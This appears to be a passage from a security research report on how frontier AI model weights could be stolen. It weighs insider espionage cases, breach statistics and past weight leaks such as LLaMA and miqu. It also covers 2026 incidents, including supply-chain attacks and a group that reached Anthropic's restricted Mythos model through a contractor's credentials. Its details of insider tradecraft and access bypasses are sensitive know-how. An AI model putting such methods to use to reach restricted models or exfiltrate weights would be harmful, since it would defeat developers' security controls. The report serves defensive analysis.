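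Investigators think he planted the recorder on September 28, which would mean OpenAI found it within about two days. But if prosecutors have the dates right, OpenAI had already missed several weeks of recording. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said in a November 23 filing that his computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. He had sorted them by date, renamed them by content and had AI transcripts of some, and he appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document that appeared to set out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

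OpenAI's physical security produced useful evidence but did not keep Alfozan out of the conference room. He had no permission to use the room, yet security cameras recorded him near it about half a dozen times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). After the listening device was discovered, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On October 5 it filmed Alfozan, who was already under suspicion, walking in and checking behind the television. Around the same day, he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder unattended elsewhere in the building.

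The alleged foreign connection is a member of the Saudi royal family whom prosecutors haven't named. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that the royal and Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on October 5. The royal urged Alfozan to join a new Saudi AI initiative, writing that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. Alfozan agreed but said he would stay until his OpenAI shares vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his bail.

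These facts look suspicious, but they would also fit a well-connected engineer taking a job in his home country. Prosecutors did not say in their filing whether the royal had asked Alfozan to record anything or steal information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026). His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers also said he was about to start parental leave and that immigration rules required his wife to leave the country by October 12.

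The case for espionage has weakened since October. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On November 24 Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The court has set the trial for January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

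OpenAI said on October 13 that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The investigation was still at an early stage, but what prosecutors have since described (recordings, transcripts and a photographed document) is consistent with that statement.

### Twitter employees and Saudi officials

An earlier case at Twitter is the clearest example here of a state recruiting a technology company's staff, because a jury convicted one of the employees. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*, a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo valued at $42,000 when he later tried to sell it online. Abouammo then repeatedly looked up private information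 about several accounts, at least one of which belonged to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. After Abouammo left Twitter, the official sent another $100,000 and apologized for the delay, and Abouammo replied by asking whether he wanted any more information from the company.

Abouammo began taking bribes for users' data as early as December 2014, but the FBI did not question him until October 2018, when he gave agents a false invoice for one of the payments. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an undeclared foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, but acquitted him on five fraud counts. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence, and the US Department of Justice's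 *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a resentencing hearing in June 2025. Abouammo also asked the Supreme Court to overturn the falsification count, because he had made the invoice in Seattle and prosecutors had charged him in San Francisco.

The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, has not stood trial. In a 2019 complaint, prosecutors alleged that Saudi representatives had persuaded him to use his work login to look up critics of the government, and that he obtained phone numbers, email addresses, IP addresses and other details that could help someone find the users. The two men allegedly searched thousands of accounts, according to Gonzales's *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia*. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* says that Alzabarah left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and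 resigned by email on the way. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him, which would mean that Twitter's own monitoring had not caught him.

### Taking secrets to the next job

In other cases, the alleged beneficiary is a rival company rather than a foreign government. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok to his own storage around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI shares. It said he later admitted taking files and trying to hide it. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but such an order only protects the company while the case continues and isn't a finding that he stole anything.

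The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people who had worked for TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips. The prosecutors alleged that one of them had left for Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and then asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's most advanced process to help his new employer win more of TSMC's orders. TSMC said its routine monitoring had detected unauthorised activity. The alleged organiser no longer had access himself, but he knew people who did, and they trusted him. Engineers often move between AI developers, so many former employees could make a similar request.

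OpenAI has been on both sides of such accusations. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over hardware secrets. OpenAI responded on November 27 with its own claims. It alleges that an engineer who joined from Apple in December 2025 and left six months later sent documents about its planned devices, including one of 76 pages, to his own accounts or phone numbers. It also alleges that he then presented OpenAI's projects to Apple managers. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denies using him to obtain confidential information and that no court has ruled on either company's claims.

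People changing jobs have an obvious motive and may not think of themselves as thieves, since they often helped create what they take. They are probably a bigger danger to methods and designs than to weights. A new employer can quietly use a design idea, but a company that ran a rival's whole model would have obvious evidence of the theft on its systems, and many of its staff would know. A company beyond the reach of American courts would have less to fear from being caught.

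### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea gets its technology workers inside companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running there, so that the employer sees a domestic connection. In July 2025 a judge sentenced one accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. The workers she helped had obtained jobs at more than 300 American companies.

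North Koreans who take jobs at foreign companies do so mainly to earn wages for their government, but the jobs also give them legitimate accounts. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied companies' source code and demanded money for it, and American prosecutors have accused one of taking export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff in security, reported in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean after a background check and four video interviews. It caught him quickly because his new laptop started loading malicious software as soon as it arrived.

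A new remote employee would normally be far from having access to an AI developer's weights. Even so, the number of companies that hired these workers is evidence that a determined state can place many people inside American firms. The workers often do the job they were hired for, and one who did it well and loaded no malware would be much harder to notice than KnowBe4's recruit.

### Money, loyalty and pressure

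Saudi officials approached Abouammo with gifts and cash and paid him for specific help. Other states recruit in similar ways. The US Department of Justice has charged two Chinese nationals with acting for China's government. The FBI's director said the two had tried to recruit American service members and had paid their sources through dead drops, hiding places where one person leaves something for another to collect.

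Abouammo's watch and payments came to about $242,000. Alfozan earned $385,000 a year at OpenAI and received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined, so a bribe the size of Abouammo's would be less than eight months of his salary. High pay may make some AI engineers harder to bribe, but a state that wants a frontier model could pay far more than Saudi officials paid for users' phone numbers. It could also offer an engineer a senior post or their own company, which would tempt ambitious people more than cash would.

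Motives are hard to separate. Ding wanted to head a successful company, and he also told a government programme that he would help his country. He may have meant it, or he may have written what he thought the officials wanted to read. If the messages in the Alfozan case are genuine, the royal appealed to Alfozan's loyalty to Saudi Arabia, and Alfozan agreed but wanted to wait for his shares. Investigators who look only for payments from a foreign government could miss someone who expects an employer or investor to reward them later.

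None of these employees is accused of acting under threat. This is only weak evidence that coercion is rare, because someone who gives in to threats against relatives abroad has a strong reason to hide it, and prosecutors can prove a theft without proving the motive. The closest cases to coercion are North Korea's workers, whose government takes most of their pay and can punish them or their families.

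Ideology does not appear as a motive in these cases either, although it has motivated some of the best-known government leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents because he objected to mass surveillance. An employee of an AI company might similarly publish its model weights because they believe nobody should have exclusive control of them. Investigators would have no buyer, payment or foreign contact to find, and once the weights were public, any attacker could get them.

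### What an insider can supply besides files

Several of these people are accused of supplying things that a file thief would not think to take, such as the contents of conversations. Executives discuss research plans, government contacts and unreleased models, often before anyone writes them down. An outside hacker who wanted to steal weights could learn from these conversations when a model will finish training or which systems the security team is worried about.

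Insiders also know where the valuable files are. Su Bin had to tell his hackers which of Boeing's files were worth stealing, and an AI company's engineer could tell an intruder which cluster (a group of linked computers) holds the weights and who can read them. Internal AI tools may be reducing this advantage. The tool that Alfozan allegedly consulted gave its user information about executives' meetings, and an outsider with a stolen employee account might get similar answers. Former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, whose complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one doesn't contain the weights.

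Physical presence is harder to replace, because a person in the building can connect a device, carry out a drive or lend somebody a badge. Such a person becomes more valuable to a foreign state when a developer isolates its weights from outside networks.

### How the employers found out

The insiders came to light in very different ways, and sometimes because of their own carelessness.

| Case | Who stood to gain | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
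|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Himself and two Chinese companies | About nineteen months | A later upload, then his appearance as another company's chief executive |
| Alfozan (alleged) | Unknown | Two days for the recorder, perhaps weeks for the recordings | A search for listening devices |
| Abouammo | Saudi officials, who paid him | Nearly four years until the FBI questioned him | An FBI investigation |
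| Alzabarah (alleged) | Saudi officials | Probably months | Reportedly a warning from intelligence officials |
| TSMC (alleged) | Tokyo Electron | Unclear | The company's routine monitoring |

Employers also handled suspects in different ways. Google questioned Ding and accepted his signed statement, and he went on to download the stolen files. Twitter questioned Alzabarah, which gave him enough warning to flee. OpenAI worked with the FBI on when to dismiss Alfozan, and said it restricted his access in the meantime. The delay gave investigators time to film him, but he could still enter the conference room. Waiting would be riskier if the suspected theft involved weights, because a single successful transfer could not be undone.

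This record omits insiders who were never caught, and those who were caught often made avoidable mistakes. Ding promoted his company at a public event while still working for Google. Abouammo tried to sell his watch online, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own identification. An experienced intelligence service would train its recruits to avoid such errors, so the insiders a developer should worry about most are probably more careful than those in the public cases. Companies can also dismiss an employee quietly to avoid publicity. Such cases rarely reach a court, and their number is unknown.

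The employees in these cases mostly used permissions that came with their jobs, or took material that many colleagues could also see. As far as is publicly known, none had to defeat a control meant to stop a particular file from being copied. If a developer limited access to its weights to a few dozen people, far fewer employees could steal them than could steal Google's chip documents, but a recruiter would also have a shorter list of people to approach.

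There is also no public evidence that any of these employees worked with hackers, though investigators might find no stolen files on the computer of an insider who only sold a login or disabled an alarm.

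## What the counts of espionage cases show, and what they miss

Individual campaigns and prosecutions show that insider theft and remote intrusion both work, but not which one thieves use more often. Finding that out would require a count of thefts sorted by whether an insider took part. Nobody has published such a count for AI companies, and the public counts of espionage in general were compiled for other purposes.

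Four collections come closest. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, collects cases of Chinese espionage around the world, and Eftimiades (2020) described the first 595. The telecommunications company Verizon counts data breaches every year, most recently in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, studies Americans who spied against their own country, most recently in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017).

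| Collection | Source material | Period | Unit of count | Who is an insider | Main split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Public reports | 2000 to 2023 | An incident, which can be one employee's theft or a worldwide hacking campaign | No such category | 46% cyber espionage |
| Eftimiades | Public information | Ten years, for the first 595 cases | A collection effort backed by the Chinese Communist Party | No such category in the published split | Half by the Ministry of State Security, almost 30% by the army |
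| Verizon | Almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers, plus public disclosures | October 2024 to November 2025 | A breach, meaning confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party | Current staff, contractors and interns, whether malicious or careless | 88% external, 12% internal |
| Herbig | Press, books and other open sources | 1947 to 2015 | A person, always an American citizen | No such category, though most held government or military jobs | Since 1990, 60% volunteers and 40% recruits |

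### Lists of Chinese espionage

CSIS calls hacking China's preferred mode of espionage, and 46% of the 224 entries on its list involve hacking. Insider theft accounts for only part of the other 54%, and the exact share is unknown. Many of those entries concern employees who took trade secrets to a Chinese competitor, but others concern undisclosed lobbying, visa fraud, the harassment of people wanted in China, and a former sailor who bought military equipment for export.

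The CSIS list leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies brought against Chinese entities. If a tenth of those suits concerned an employee who took files, those cases would be as numerous as all the non-cyber entries on the list.

The choice of what to count matters even more. One entry, for March 2021, covers a campaign against Microsoft's email software that hit more than 30,000 organisations. Another, for May 2006, covers a single person who stole trade secrets from General Motors. Hacking makes up 46% of the list by incident, but it would make up more than 99% by victim because of that one campaign.

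The list also has plain errors. The same break-in at NASA appears in identical words under April 2005 and April 2006, and Jerry Lee, a former CIA officer, appears under both 2012 and 2019. An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 entries and put private Chinese citizens at 30% of the identified actors, compared with 41% now. CSIS admits that the list is "more anecdotal than we would like". Many entries rest on charges that no court had tested when CSIS added them.

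Eftimiades's larger collection had 274 cases when The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) published the first findings, and 855 according to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025). By April 2025 it had reached about 900, according to Small Wars Journal's *Understanding Chinese Espionage Through 900 Cases* (2025). The published findings divide cases by sponsor, which doesn't show whether a case involved an insider or a remote intrusion, because the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy service, both runs hackers and recruits employees. Still, Eftimiades thinks Chinese espionage relies on an overwhelming volume of operations by all kinds of citizens, often with little tradecraft. If he is right, people matter more to Chinese espionage than a list of famous hacks would suggest.

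Eftimiades asked in Breaking Defense whether his 595 cases were 90% of the total or 10%. He didn't know. In the same article, he cites the FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new counter-intelligence case involving China every ten hours. That is about 876 a year, more than his 595 cases. An opened case may come to nothing, but the public sees very few of them.

### Breaches at ordinary companies

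Verizon's dataset is much larger, covering more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Outsiders were responsible for 88% and insiders for 12%. The insider figure is often wrongly cited as evidence about malicious insiders, but it includes mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person, which account for about 8% of all breaches. Deliberate misuse of access accounts for only 3% to 4%, or 766 breaches.

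Even deliberate misuse is mostly not meant to cause harm. The full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), attributes 60% of it to convenience, typically an employee emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. Another 33% had a financial motive, and 4% had an espionage motive. Verizon's categories also differ from the ones used here. It counts former employees as external, so someone who leaves a company and then asks old colleagues for its secrets is an outsider, and it puts suppliers in a separate category.

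Insiders may account for a little over 1% of the espionage breaches Verizon recorded. *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, gives espionage as a motive in 13% of breaches. Verizon recorded motives for 18,175 breaches, so about 2,360 involved espionage. If the 4% espionage share holds for all 766 cases of misuse, insiders were responsible for about 31 of those breaches.

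That is probably too low, because Verizon also describes financially motivated insiders who take data to a new employer or start a competing business. Linwei Ding, who founded a company in China while copying Google's files, could fit either motive. Adding all of the roughly 253 financially motivated insiders raises the insider share to about 11%, which is too high because some of them must have wanted customers' personal details for fraud. The true share in Verizon's data is probably between the two figures, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from how analysts code motives.

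The count of hacking cases is also distorted, because Verizon now collects data in bulk from major espionage campaigns. A campaign that hits hundreds of firms can add hundreds of breaches, while nobody can collect data on insider thefts in bulk. Espionage's share of breaches also varies between editions of Verizon's report more than actual spying probably does. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, espionage was a motive in 3% of manufacturing breaches in one edition and 20% in the next. In the 2026 edition it was 15%.

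Verizon counts 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and attributes 100% of them, after rounding, to outsiders. Insiders probably steal data from these firms more often than that figure suggests, for example by taking a customer list to a new job, but the firms rarely notice or the contributors who supply the data never hear of it. The share attributed to insiders also varies from 1% to 20% between regions, and Verizon cautions that its view of a region depends on disclosure laws and on where its contributors do business.

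### Americans who spied

Herbig counts only American citizens, so her 209 cases exclude foreign hackers working from Beijing or Moscow and cannot be used to compare insider espionage with remote intrusion. They are more useful for understanding how insiders begin spying.

Of the 67 who started in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and relatives or friends recruited the rest. Most of these recent spies (68%) received no payment. Money was a motive for 28%, down from 45% among those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22%. About a quarter of the recent spies were caught before they had passed on anything.

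Herbig's cases mainly concern government secrets, and 78% of the recent spies committed what she calls classic espionage, which means passing national defence information to a foreign government. Trade secrets are a small part of her subject. She also writes that governments can now steal directly across networks, "threatening to make spies obsolete".

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, calculated yearly rates from a similar list of people. From 1990 to 2019, the chance of committing an espionage-related crime and being identified was about 1 in 13.1 million a year for a native-born American and about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born resident. At those rates, an AI developer with 5,000 employees, all of them foreign-born, could expect one to be identified as a spy every 440 years.

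That result is useless because most of the people in the calculation never handle anything a foreign state wants, so we can infer very little from them about people who do. The victims were also unusual. The government was the victim in 83.3% of instances, and about two-thirds of the offences against it were violations of arms-export law.

### How detection can reverse a comparison

All these collections contain only thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed. Suppose a public record shows 50 intrusions and 50 insider thefts. The true total for each type is 50 divided by the share of thefts of that type that becomes public, so the totals depend heavily on the two shares.

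| | Intrusions | Insider thefts |
|---|---|---|
| In the public record | 50 | 50 |
| True number, if 10% of intrusions and 25% of insider thefts become public | 500 | 200 |
| True number, if 25% of intrusions and 10% of insider thefts become public | 200 | 500 |

The same record supports opposite conclusions depending on how many times likelier one kind of theft is to come to light than the other, and the record doesn't show that ratio. The routes would still be equal if both rates were 10% or both were 1%.

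The CSIS list can't reliably show whether outsiders or insiders account for more cases, because the two sides are close to even and a modest difference in detection would reverse them. Verizon's count of all breaches is much stronger evidence. Breaches by outsiders outnumber deliberate misuse by about 26 to 1, so they would have to be about 26 times as likely to be recorded for the true numbers to be equal. For espionage alone, the ratio is about 75 to 1 if financially motivated insiders are left out, and about 8 to 1 if all of them are included. An eightfold difference in detection is conceivable when one side's data arrive in bulk.

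Nobody has measured either detection rate, and the only evidence is indirect. It is hard to see how anyone could measure them, since case counts exclude undiscovered thefts.

Intrusions are easier to count than insider thefts, partly because investigators who find a new backdoor at one company can publish its traces for other companies to search for. One discovery can expose dozens of victims, some of whom had noticed nothing. Discovering one dishonest engineer doesn't help anyone find the next. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise the hackers they catch, while employers have no such reason to publicise a thief on their own staff.

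A count of prosecutions overrepresents insiders, because American prosecutors can arrest an engineer in California but can seldom reach a hacker in China. A count of security companies' reports overrepresents hackers, and CSIS mixes both kinds of source. Disclosure laws don't correct the imbalance, because many of them concern personal data, and a company that loses only a design may have no duty to tell the public.

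Some insiders go undetected far longer than the hackers whose campaigns investigators have measured. The CSIS entries include Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2008 and who had been acting on Chinese orders since at least 1979. They also include Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 2020 and who was accused of passing on secrets from 2001 to 2010. Some of the 36 people Herbig added to the database after its 2008 edition had also spied long before 2008. These are extreme examples, and they show late detection rather than none. But if insiders take longer to find, more of them will be missing from the record on any given date.

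Verizon attributes part of the recent fall in recorded misuse to changes in its contributors and in their ability to detect malicious insiders. It also reports that employers have caught numerous breaches simply by reviewing what departing employees did on company systems. If many employers find insiders this way, the figures are more likely to miss people who steal and stay in their jobs than people who steal and leave.

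On balance, the evidence suggests that public counts miss a larger share of insider thefts than of intrusions. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from ordinary companies, where security staff watch for hackers more closely than they watch colleagues.

### Why surveys of cost don't settle it

A rarer kind of theft could still be the bigger problem if it did more damage. Tromblay (2025) writes in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, that insiders "remain the most damaging vector" of Chinese economic espionage. This claim is about harm, while the CSIS view that hacking is China's preferred mode is about frequency, so both can be true. None of the four collections measures harm in a way that could test Tromblay's claim.

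Security vendors and consultancies publish figures for the cost of breaches, including those that insiders cause, but these figures are weak evidence here. IBM's latest survey, as described in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, covered 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, so it can't show how common breaches are. The average cost for American companies was $11.5 million, up 11% in a year because of higher regulatory fines and business costs.

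Surveys that measure the cost of a breach by lost customer data, fines and downtime could understate the harm from stolen weights, because a developer whose weights were copied might suffer none of these. Another problem is that surveys of insider costs often count employees' carelessness, and sometimes stolen passwords, as insider incidents. Many of the companies that publish these surveys also sell products to protect against insiders.

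### From ordinary companies to AI developers

For ordinary companies, the counts show with reasonable confidence that outsiders cause far more breaches than malicious employees do, and that most breaches that begin inside a company are mistakes. They also show that China has repeatedly used both hacking and insiders to get commercial secrets. Among espionage breaches, hacking probably accounts for more victims than insiders do, though this is less certain. The counts don't show how likely either method is to succeed, because they leave out failed attempts and companies that nobody attacked.

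The share of breaches motivated by espionage varies widely by industry. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 13% of breaches on average, but 5% in construction, 16% in the information sector and 71% at utilities. A power company that planned its defences around the average would badly misjudge its attackers. A frontier AI developer is not an ordinary company either, so the average may also be a poor guide to its attackers.

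Most companies in the data were victims of criminals looking for an easy target. Verizon found ransomware, which locks or steals data for ransom, in 48% of breaches. A criminal who fails to get into one company can try another, but a state that wants a particular frontier model has only a few places to get it. That gives the state a reason to recruit an insider if hacking fails, or to try both at once. Several states may be targeting the same developer simultaneously. Government agencies may be a better comparison for model developers, since they also hold a few secrets that foreign states have wanted for decades. They have screened their staff for just as long, but both spies and hackers have still got in.

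A developer's own defences would also change the ratio of intrusions to insider thefts. The companies in Verizon's data were often easy to hack, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Imagine a group of such companies that suffers 100 intrusions and 10 insider thefts a year. If better network security stops 90 of the intrusions but none of the insider thefts, 10 of each remain. The total falls from 110 to 20, but a company that still assumed intrusions were ten times as common as insider thefts would spend too little of its security budget on insiders.

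There are also very few frontier developers, perhaps a dozen. Averages are less reliable for such a small group, so the first theft could easily come by the less common route.

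## Model weights that have leaked, and real breaches at AI companies

At least three sets of private model weights have ended up on the public internet. This sample is tiny compared with Verizon's 22,000 breaches, but it involves the kind of file a thief would want from a frontier developer. One leak followed a break-in, while in the other two, the developer had already given copies of the weights to people outside the company.

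### Three leaks

NovelAI, an online service that generates stories and pictures, was breached on October 6, 2022, according to a copy of a Wikipedia article at iiab.live, which mentions only source code. The next month NovelAI's developer, Anlatan (2022), sent a takedown notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, accusing a user of distributing its "model and development code" for the second time. The repository's name described a version for graphics cards with little memory, so the leak almost certainly included weights that people could run at home.

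Anlatan listed 23 copies of the repository made by other users. GitHub could remove those copies from its site but not the files people had already downloaded. Anlatan was sixteen months old when it was breached and had kept its code in a private repository. Neither account explains how the intruders got in, so an insider could have helped, though nobody appears to have alleged it.

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within days, somebody posted a link to the full model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model spread through BitTorrent, which lets people download files from one another, so Meta could not stop it by shutting down one server. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of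 a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in an identifier meant for tracing leaks, but the file was still available days later. Such an identifier can help a company find out whose copy leaked, but it can't undo the leak. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that it should have expected the model to spread, given the "seemingly minimal protections" on its release (Hawley, 2023). They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

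The third leak began around January 28, 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", according to VentureBeat. The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (its numbers were stored less precisely to save memory). Mensch apparently didn't demand its removal. He commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution".

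Mistral had built the model by training Llama 2 further and was already working on better ones. The Decoder reported that the leaked copy matched or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model in most early tests, and that in one test only GPT-4 did better. A leaked model can therefore be among the best that the public can download even when its developer is already working on better ones.

No well-documented leak of a developer's private weights emerged in 2025 or 2026. Alper's Reuters report from autumn 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, said that few cases of stolen weights were known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, although the NovelAI breach looks like one. The report focuses on the most capable AI systems, so it may have left out a small company's image generator, and it may not count the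 sharing of LLaMA and miqu as theft.

### Breaches that apparently stopped short of the weights

By April 2023, a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says the hacker stole details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. A later Reuters report in The Indian Express says the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI responded that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's staff shared research widely and a company-wide channel may well have contained details about GPT-4. If so, the hacker obtained algorithmic insights without reaching the weights.

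In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP reached two AI developers through TanStack, a set of free programming tools that many companies build into their software. The group published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that the hackers had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property. The theft could still have led to a larger breach, because stolen credentials can give access to other systems until the company cancels them.

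The same attack hit a developer's device at Mistral. For a few hours, the malware also published poisoned versions of the software kits that Mistral gives its customers. Mistral (2026) found no impact on its infrastructure. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that TeamPCP then offered about 450 of the company's repositories for roughly $25,000 and said they included code for training and delivering models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public proof that the files were genuine. The files on offer totaled about 5 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the hackers can't have been selling the weights of a large model.

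The breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had more consequences for its customers. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the hackers had also obtained information about customers' secret AI projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reports that the hackers auctioned the stolen data. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor.

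Information from Mercor then helped a group of enthusiasts reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and gave more than 40 organisations access to it, but considered it too dangerous for general release. Tech Brew (2026) reports that a private group on Discord, a chat service, gained access the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

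These accounts are all based on a Bloomberg report. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and it was still using the model when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. If the contractor's employee knowingly shared the login, which seems likely for a member of the group, this is the closest public case to a mixed operation against a frontier developer. In that case, an insider provided the login and earlier hackers provided the directions, though nobody suggests that they planned it together. The group could only use the model, so Anthropic could end its access, which Meta and Mistral could not do once their weights had leaked.

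Some exposures happened without a theft. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), an xAI employee published a key on GitHub that gave access to the company's private models, including some apparently made for SpaceX and Tesla. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error.

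| Incident | Route | What got out or came within reach | Weights touched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Break-in by unknown means | Model and source code | Yes, almost certainly |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Somebody shared a copy after the release to approved researchers | The full model | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Outsider in the internal messaging system | Design details | No, according to press reports |
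| miqu, 2024 | A customer's employee | Compressed copy of an older model | Yes |
| xAI, 2025 | Key published by mistake | Use of private models | No sign of it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Poisoned software library | Training data, perhaps details of customers' projects | No sign of it |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's credentials and a guess | Use of the model | Anthropic has no evidence of it |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Poisoned software library | Two devices and some credentials | OpenAI found no evidence of it |
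| Mistral, May 2026 | Poisoned software library | One device, and 450 repositories by the hackers' account | No sign of it |

The reassuring entries in the last column come mainly from the companies themselves, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. In 2026 the security firm Hacktron also reached OpenAI's main code repository, and another firm, Cathedral, said it had reached Anthropic's internal messages. In July 2026, OpenAI traced a break-in at Hugging Face to its own models under test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

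### State hackers and AI developers

Public evidence that states have tried to breach AI developers is limited, and none of it confirms an attempt to steal weights. The most direct case is a 2024 phishing campaign by a China-linked group that the security company Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter. Its targets included OpenAI employees, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*.

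The same article describes a campaign in which another China-aligned group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. Recipients who were fooled reached a fake Microsoft login page that captured passwords and one-time codes. Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted intelligence on American AI policy, so Anthropic's name was only the lure. But anyone who can impersonate a senior Anthropic employee to a policy analyst could try the same trick on an Anthropic engineer.

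Google tied one of the largest attacks in a recent wave against shared AI software infrastructure to hackers linked to North Korea, the Center for AI Safety reported. The wave of attacks put backdoors on developers' computers. Even if the hackers wanted only money, the backdoors would have given them the kind of access that a theft of weights could start from.

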